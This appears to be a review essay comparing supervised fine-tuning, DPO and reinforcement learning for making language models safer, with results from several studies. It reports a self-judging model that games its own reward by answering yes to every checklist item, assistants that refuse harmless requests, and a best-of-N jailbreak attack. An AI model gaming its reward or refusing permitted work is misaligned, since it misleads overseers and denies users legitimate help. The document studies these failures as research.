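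The wording of the judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Tan and colleagues tried five prompts for judging factuality on 200 model-written continuations. GPT-OSS-120B found definite hallucinations in 93 per cent of the continuations under the strictest prompt and in 43 per cent under the most lenient. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 82 and 16 per cent. The word "safe" is at least as vague as "factual", and the safety prompt in the Meta study does little to define it.

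### What a wrong verdict teaches

In online DPO, a wrong verdict on a pair reverses the direction of the update. Suppose each pair contains one safe and one unsafe text, and the judge confuses them with probability $e$, independently of their content. At the start of training, the average update is then $1 - 2e$ times the update from a perfect judge. With 10 per cent errors, the average update is 80 per cent as large, and with 50 per cent errors the policy learns nothing about safety. In judge-filtered likelihood, the same judge would make the policy imitate an unsafe text in a fraction $e$ of cases, much as an imprecise filter lets wrong programs into the training data.

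The judge's independent errors mostly slow training down. Systematic errors are worse because they all move the policy in the same direction, and repeating the judgment doesn't correct them.

Choosing the best of many candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose all sixteen rollouts for a prefix are unsafe and the judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of unsafe texts. The chance that it passes at least one of the sixteen is $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56 per cent, and that text will usually be chosen. The best-of-N attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has the same problem with the opposite error. It samples up to 10,000 answers to one request and picks the one that a judge considers most harmful, and much of its reported success came from answers that the judge wrongly marked as harmful. More rollouts therefore give the policy more good text to learn from, but also more of the judge's mistakes.

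### Teaching the policy to judge itself

A policy that can judge its own text needs no separate judge after training. Tan and colleagues call their version of this post-thinking. Their combined loss trains the policy to imitate the training judge's written judgments, and they weighted that term five times as heavily as the DPO term.

The policy writes eight continuations of a prefix, judges each eight times and keeps the one with the best average verdict. The table compares this with other ways of choosing a continuation. Both trained models used sixteen rollouts per prefix, and GPT-OSS-120B assigned all the safety scores.

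| Continuation used | Base model | Online DPO | Online DPO with self-judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 76.9 | 92.7 | 94.6 |
| Average of eight samples | 79.2 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Best of eight by the policy's own verdicts | – | – | 98.2 |
| Best of eight by the tuned 8B judge | 90.2 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| Best of eight by GPT-OSS-120B | 94.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

The policy's own verdicts raise the score from 95.6 to 98.2, about two thirds of the way to the 99.4 that GPT-OSS-120B achieves as the selector. The 99.4 is more a ceiling than an independent result, because GPT-OSS-120B both picks the continuation and grades it. Surprisingly, the policy's verdicts work better than those of the tuned judge it learned from, which reach 97.0. Most of that advantage is on XSTest's harmful questions, where the policy's verdicts score 88.5 and the judge's score 76.5. This may be because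 the policy, unlike the tuned judge, is given the question when it judges its answer.

GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts are not entirely stable. On ToxiGen, it picked the safest of eight continuations by the base model, then rated 86.8 per cent of its own picks safe, compared with 89.0 per cent of the tuned judge's picks. A perfectly consistent judge would rate its own picks at least as safe as any other selector's, so gaps of a point or two between selectors mean little.

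If the tuned judge chooses among eight samples from the base model, the safety score is 90.2 without any training of the policy, close to what online DPO reaches with a single continuation. On XSTest's harmful questions, this approach scores 81.0, while the trained model's most likely answers score 52.5. A developer who expects to generate little text might do better to pay for the judge during generation than for training. With heavy use, generating and judging eight samples for every prompt would soon cost more than the training run.

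Online DPO with sixteen rollouts scores 92.7 here but 91.1 in the ablation, most likely because the training recipe changed. In the self-judging experiments, Tan and colleagues dropped the original continuation from the candidates and increased the judgments from five to eight, and they may have retrained the comparison models in the same way. Dropping the original cannot explain the rise by itself, because the ablation run with sixteen rollouts and no original scored only 88.9. Their main claim is that self-judgments raise safety by 3.5 points, from 91.1 to 94.6, but the gain is 1.9 points when measured against 92.7.

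A policy trained to judge itself can learn to answer "Safe" almost every time. As the policy gets safer, more of its pairs consist of two safe texts, so nearly all the judgments it imitates end in "Safe". When Tan and colleagues trained on all the pairs, the policy labelled fewer than 10 per cent of a balanced test set "Unsafe", although half of it was unsafe. They fixed this by computing the judgment loss only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe text, which brought accuracy to about 86 per cent.

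The skill may also be narrow. In a parallel experiment, Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge its own solutions to mathematics problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it judged correctly 51.8 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing. On the easy problems of GSM8K, it accepted 95.5 per cent of its right solutions but rejected only 45.3 per cent of the wrong ones. A model that judges the safety of its own text could similarly miss many unsafe outputs once nearly all of its outputs are safe, and its overall accuracy would still be high.

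### When the policy supplies its own reward

The Meta policy learns to judge, but its reward still comes from outside. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) removed the outside judge and had one model both write and score answers in instruction-following tasks. A language model first turned each request into a checklist, with items such as "exactly three bullet points" and "mentions Paris", and the policy then judged its own answer item by item. Fixed rules can also check such requirements, so the researchers could see whether the answers were really improving.

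Accuracy on IFEval fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 training steps while the measured reward rose. The model had learned to answer yes to almost every item, a failure Dash and colleagues call always-yes collapse.

They give two causes. The model tends to be overconfident about exactly the kind of answer it finds easy to write, so its mistakes as a writer and as a judge coincide. Training can also raise the reward by changing the judge. If $R_\theta$ is the score from a judge with the same parameters as the policy, the gradient of the expected reward is

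$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\right]$$

The left-hand term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The right-hand term raises the scores of answers the model already gives, whether or not higher scores are warranted. It is zero when the judge is separate and fixed. The Meta policy avoids raising scores this way because it is never rewarded for judging its own text favourably.

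Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the model as a judge. They trained it on examples with known labels and on recent answers where several of its verdicts agreed, and penalised it for voting yes on answers that had failed the checklist. After 100 steps, accuracy was 76.3 per cent with three votes per item and 77.0 per cent with eight, both modest gains over 73.9. With the same kind of checklist and GPT-OSS-20B as an outside judge, accuracy reached 82.4 per cent after 200 steps.

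Freezing the judge avoids the collapse but may also prevent any improvement. When a fixed copy of the initial policy scored the answers, accuracy after 200 steps was 73.8 per cent, no better than before training. For safety, this suggests that a developer without a stronger model should first work on labelled examples for the judge. Tan and colleagues used such examples to turn a near-random 8-billion-parameter judge into a usable one.

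Checklists make a judge less likely to reject good answers, but they don't help it catch bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 55 per cent of correct answers when it judged them whole, and 86 per cent of the requirements that were met when it judged each one separately. It rejected about 71 per cent of failures in both cases. If the same held for safety, splitting "Is this text safe?" into narrower questions would lead the judge to reject far fewer harmless continuations, but it would still pass nearly three in ten failures.

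## The same comparison in assistants that receive harmful requests

For a chat assistant, the request replaces the prefix and the answer replaces the continuation. SFT trains the assistant to imitate a good answer, while preference training uses a comparison of two answers. An assistant can produce safe but useless text by refusing every request in fluent English, whereas the Meta model trained on its own samples did so by printing symbols.

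### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used both methods in turn to train an assistant to be harmless. They used no human labels of harmful answers, relying instead on about ten written principles, the "constitution".

The supervised stage begins with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which readily answers harmful requests. For example, it recommends an app to a user who wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The researchers prompt the same assistant to criticise its answer against one principle and then rewrite it. The new version explains that accessing the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. After several rounds, each using a random principle, they fine-tune a pretrained model to give the last version in reply to the original request. This is SFT on rewrites with the harmful request left in place, except that the assistant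 does the rewriting. Repeated revision made the answers progressively less harmful, and writing a critique first worked better than revising straight away.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on these choices and on human judgments of helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

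The researchers saw the supervised stage mainly as preparation, because a model that already writes some good answers needs less exploration and a shorter second stage. They reported that each stage significantly improved the model. Crowdworkers found the final assistant less harmful than equally helpful assistants trained on human labels of harm.

Reinforcement learning improved on the SFT model, but that stage also involved more training and introduced human judgments of helpfulness, so this result does not establish whether reinforcement learning would beat SFT given the same resources.

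### A better teacher in the second stage

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) argues that much of the apparent gain from AI feedback in such two-stage recipes arose because the model that wrote the supervised answers was weaker than the model that gave the feedback. The second stage then changes the teacher as well as the loss, and SFT on the stronger model's answers might have produced some of the same improvement.

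The Meta study largely avoids this problem because its rewriter and training judge came from the same model, but it may affect a more recent comparison that strongly favours using both stages.

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, made released models safer without changing their weights. Their patch is a set of 50 trainable vectors, placed before every input, that the model processes as if they were tokens. They trained it first with SFT on text from a safer model, then with DPO, using the safer model's text as chosen and the original model's as rejected.

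On openings from RealToxicityPrompts, SFT alone produced text that was fluent but about as toxic as the unpatched model's. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Using both gave low toxicity with a much smaller loss of fluency. After SFT, the patched model favoured the chosen text in about half of the preference pairs, as expected by chance, and this share rose only during DPO.

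However, the DPO stage had better target texts than the SFT stage. The safer model wrote both sets, but only the DPO texts were selected for low toxicity. For SFT, Arif and colleagues used the model's output when it always picks the most probable token. For DPO, they sampled 25 texts per prompt, took the least toxic one as the chosen text and dropped pairs without a clear difference in toxicity. Running SFT on the least toxic samples would show how much of DPO's advantage remains.

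| Model | Toxic rate, original (%) | Toxic rate, safer model (%) | Toxic rate, patched (%) | Perplexity, safer model | Perplexity, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 46.7 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 35.8 | 45.8 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 12.6 |

The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 samples is toxic. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a separate model, and lower perplexity usually means more fluent writing. Two of the three patched models were less toxic than their teacher, which would be hard to achieve by imitating the teacher's average output. The patched Llama-3-8B was more toxic than its teacher and clearly less fluent, so using both stages does not always avoid the damage.

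These prompts are sentence openings, so the experiment is more like the Meta study than a test of an assistant. Arif and colleagues also trained patches to refuse harmful requests, but they compared SFT alone with DPO alone only on toxicity.

### A model that almost never refuses

DPO did much worse on a small Brazilian assistant. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) describe a 1.72-billion-parameter Portuguese model that, after ordinary instruction tuning, responded safely to only about 1 to 3 per cent of 218 harmful requests. They tried DPO three times, twice on the model's first generation and once on its second.

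The first and third attempts used ready-made preference pairs, about 28,400 of them in the third, and neither made the model safer. In the second attempt, the model produced the pairs itself, with a refusal as the chosen answer and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The model learned to rank nearly all of its training pairs correctly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

The training log offers a possible explanation. At the end of training, the average reward of the chosen answers was 0.85 and the margin was 1.03, with $\beta = 0.1$. Dividing the rewards by $\beta$ gives the change in log-probability. The refusals had gained 8.5 nats, making them about 4,900 times as likely as before, and the harmful answers had lost 1.8 nats, making them about a sixth as likely. If a refusal began with a probability of one in a million, training would have raised it to about half a per cent,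 and the model would still comply almost every time.

DPO compares the policy with its starting point, so the model can rank every pair correctly while refusals remain very rare. This differs from likelihood displacement, because the chosen answers did become more likely. Menezes and colleagues similarly conclude that the training measure compares two fixed texts, while the model's behaviour depends on which words it generates freely.

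The failure may be due more to this run than to DPO. A margin has no upper limit, although Menezes and colleagues call this one perfect. At 1.03, a pair still has a weight of about 0.26 in the gradient, roughly half its initial weight, so training was incomplete after 153 steps. A longer run might have made refusals common.

SFT worked on the same kind of model. Menezes and colleagues trained the second generation for three passes on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers and 1,700 general examples. The final model refused 97.2 per cent of the 218 harmful requests, and a manual check of the six apparent failures found only one real case of harmful compliance. SFT suits a model like this because the SFT loss depends on the absolute probability of the refusal. If the model gives the refusal a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 nats, and training keeps pushing strongly until the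 model is likely to write the refusal.

In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, Pant (2025) trained an even smaller model, OPT-350M, on Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. SFT used only the preferred answer in each pair, while DPO used both.

| Training | Harmless answers (%) | Helpful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 22 |
| SFT | 48 | 56 |
| DPO | 36 | 46 |
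| SFT, then DPO | 44 | 66 |

Each percentage comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven points, and the differences in harmlessness could be due to chance. The gains in helpfulness are much larger. Pant writes that the combination did best on every measure, although SFT alone scored higher on harmlessness. DPO also had a weaker setup. It trained a small set of added weights for one pass through the data, while SFT updated the whole model over two passes.

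The Brazilian experiment supports the order of stages in *Constitutional AI*, which starts with SFT to make good answers reasonably likely. In the work on cheating, He and colleagues also needed to start with SFT for their smaller model. Preference training can also make a model that already behaves well worse. When Razin and colleagues used DPO on pairs of refusals, their chat models refused less.

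### Fresh answers, more steps and more compute

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (*QA-LIGN*, 2025) compared DPO with reinforcement learning on an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, which others had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The training data were 1,600 plainly harmful prompts. The DPO pairs were fixed in advance. In each pair, the chosen answer came from Meta's safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the rejected answer came from the uncensored model.

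They first used SFT on 500 examples to teach the model to write a draft, reflect on the draft's faults and write a revision. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with GRPO, using a judge that applies a checklist of 167 questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to both the draft and the revision.

| Training | Attack success, six standard test sets (%) | Attack success, HarmBench sets (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
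|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 100 steps | 34.9 | 67.3 | 4.8 |
| DPO, 800 steps | 18.4 | 43.0 | 6.5 |
| SFT on the format, then GRPO, 100 steps | 18.7 | 51.8 | 0.7 |

After 100 steps, GRPO was far ahead of DPO on the standard tests, but 800 steps of DPO closed the gap. The amount of training therefore mattered as much as the choice of method. On the HarmBench sets, most of which disguise the request, the longer DPO run did better on six of the seven sets and much worse on the seventh. Training used only undisguised requests for both methods, so the disguised ones test generalisation, and these results give no clear sign that training on fresh answers generalises better.

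Comparing GRPO and DPO by number of steps also leaves out a large difference in computation. With 16 prompts per update, five answers per prompt and 167 questions, the formula from Dineen and colleagues gives 13,360 judge calls per update, or about 1.3 million for the whole GRPO run. DPO on fixed pairs needs no judge calls during training. The GRPO scores also count only the revised answer. Harmful text often remained in the draft, so a developer would have to hide it from users.

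The SFT model in this experiment was still largely unsafe. The success rate of attacks on it fell from 91.2 to 80.6 per cent on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, but rose from 40.9 to 61.2 per cent on another set, ALERT. These results are weak evidence about SFT as a safety method, because the 500 examples mainly taught the model to draft, reflect and revise.

The judge was a frozen copy of the same uncensored model. In Dash and colleagues' experiment on following instructions, using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge brought no improvement. It may work better for safety because a model can recognise a harmful answer and still write one. Stronger models had also written the checklist, so the uncensored model only had to answer specific questions, not define harm itself.

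Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCap*, compared all three kinds of training under more equal conditions. They started from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model that accepts images as well as text, and used the same data and number of steps for each method. Their method, SafeCap, has the model describe an image before answering a question about it. They trained it with GRPO, rewarding both safe, useful answers and descriptions that let a text-only model reach the same verdict on safety.

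The average score on five safety tests was 40.4 before training, 43.2 after SFT, 41.4 after DPO and 59.4 after SafeCap. Three shorter SafeCap runs with different random seeds averaged 50.8, with a spread of about one point, so SafeCap's lead is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. SFT and DPO differ by less than two points, which is too small a difference to rank them.

SafeCap's lead has several possible causes. Unlike SFT and DPO, it generates eight new answers per prompt. Ma and colleagues also tested every method with the description written first, a format designed for SafeCap. SafeCap's score rose from 35.8 to 84.0 on FigStep, a test that shows harmful requests as images of text, and this accounts for about half of its total gain.

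Using the model's own answers without reinforcement learning has had mixed results, and it failed in the second Brazilian attempt. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found modest benefits for DPO when they compared ready-made pairs with pairs chosen from 50 answers by the model being trained. The model's own answers cut the rate of harmful answers from 66.3 to 58.1 per cent for Alpaca-7B and from 7.6 to 3.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B. For a Mistral model, the rate was below 0.2 per cent with either kind of pair. The rule for selecting answers changed along with their source, so these gains may not come from using the model's own text.

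### Refusing harmless requests

The assistant Anthropic built before *Constitutional AI* was over-cautious because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. It often declined to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the *Constitutional AI* evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

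In SFT, much of how an assistant responds to harmful requests depends on the mixture of training examples. Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals and helpful answers the same and varied the share of general examples from 10 to 60 per cent.

| General examples in the mixture | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 32.4 |
| 40% | 93.8 | 8.8 |
| 50% | 87.5 | 5.9 |
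| 60% | 93.8 | 11.8 |

The test has 16 harmful and 34 harmless requests, so one answer changes the first score by about six points and the second by about three. The only clear trend is the sharp fall in over-refusal as general examples rise from 10 to 40 per cent. This is consistent with an earlier accident, in which Menezes and colleagues greatly increased the number of refusals without adding general examples, and the resulting model refused half of the harmless requests. Their final model, with 48 per cent general examples, refused 9.2 per cent of a larger set of 184.

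The general examples restrain the model much as the copied passages do in SFT on rewrites.

Preference training and reinforcement learning can discourage refusals through the score. Dineen and colleagues rate helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from −1 to 1 and give an answer the reward

$$r = \min\left(s_{\text{harmless}},\; \frac{s_{\text{helpful}} + s_{\text{honest}} + s_{\text{harmless}}}{3}\right)$$

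An answer that scores 1 for helpfulness, 1 for honesty and −1 for harmlessness gets −1 overall, so good writing cannot offset harm, whereas it partly could in the Meta study. A bare refusal that is honest and harmless but as unhelpful as possible gets 0.33. If it also offers a useful alternative and scores 0.5 for helpfulness, it gets 0.83. The GRPO model refused only 0.7 per cent of harmless requests, compared with about 5 per cent for the uncensored model it started from.

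Ma and colleagues instead multiply usefulness by a factor that shrinks as risk rises. If a judge rates an answer's usefulness $u$ and its risk $h$ from 0 to 5, the answer earns $u \times 0.35^h$. A fully useful answer earns 5 with no risk, 1.75 with a risk of 1 and about 0.6 with a risk of 2. A risk-free refusal with a usefulness of 1 earns 1, which is more than the fully useful answer earns with a risk of 2 but less than it earns with a risk of 1. They chose this form partly because subtracting a penalty for risk can reward the model for saying almost nothing.

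Even so, SafeCap may have made the model too cautious. One of the five safety tests, MSSBench, also measures whether the model answers safe requests. It is the only test on which the SafeCap version of Qwen3.5-4B-Base got worse, from 52.9 to 49.3.

As in the Meta study, a model can score well on safety because it is incompetent. Before training, a 2-billion-parameter model scored well on FigStep because it often described the blank list in the image without carrying out the harmful request. After training, 81 of its 500 answers changed from safe to harmful, and in 66 of those cases the earlier answer had only described the list. Arif and colleagues found a similar effect with a patch trained against gender bias. It cut the toxic rate on another test from 100 per cent to zero, but the text also became far more repetitive, and they warn against counting the lower rate as a real improvement.

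### What remains after further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished assistant for their own purposes, which can undo its safety training even when the new examples are harmless. Zhang and colleagues tested how well safety training survives such fine-tuning. For SFT, they compared fixed refusals with natural answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. For DPO, they compared ready-made pairs with pairs selected from the model's own answers.

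Their selection rule also discourages blunt refusals. A reward model scores helpfulness $r$, and a cost model scores harm $c$, which is negative for safe answers. The safe answer with the lowest product $rc$ becomes the chosen text. For example, an answer with a helpfulness of 2 and a harm score of −5 has a product of −10, so it is chosen over a refusal with scores of −1 and −6, which has a product of +6.

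The table gives the percentage of harmful answers to AdvBench requests, first after safety training and then after more fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

| Starting model | Method | Fixed refusals or ready-made pairs | Natural answers or own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |
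| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 0.1 → 75.4 | 0.2 → 71.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | DPO | 7.6 → 48.5 | 3.5 → 45.8 |
| Alpaca-7B | DPO | 66.3 → 86.8 | 58.1 → 84.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DPO gives greater safety straight after training. Their data do not settle this, because DPO started from instruction-tuned models and used 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, while SFT started from raw pretrained models and used 10,000 prompts of which only 1,000 were harmful. In the closest comparison, between two Mistral models trained with the better data, the DPO model gave almost no harmful answers, while about 10 per cent of the SFT model's answers were harmful. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both models gave harmful answers to about 70 per cent of requests.

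The choice of target made a larger difference within SFT. All three models were safer when trained on natural answers than on fixed refusals, both before and after the extra fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fixed refusal as a habit with little connection to the meaning of the request. In their tests, a model learned to give a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, in roughly 100 steps.

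They also measured the gradient that each kind of target produces in the model's final layer. Its size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed string and 7.3 for natural answers. Natural answers are closer to what the model would write anyway, so learning them requires a smaller change, which later training may be less likely to undo. This can be only part of the explanation, because across all their SFT runs, the later decline in safety correlated only weakly (0.28) with how unlikely the trained model's safety answers were under the original model. Natural answers are also longer and more varied than fixed refusals, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

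If the explanation is right, the rewrites in the Meta study should last better than stock refusals, since they vary with the page and keep much of the author's wording. It is less clear whether online training lasts better than SFT. Zhang and colleagues fixed their preference pairs before training, so their DPO results are not evidence about online training. The cheating experiment by He and colleagues gave mixed evidence, since their method PEARL outlasted SFT on the larger model but ordinary GRPO did not.
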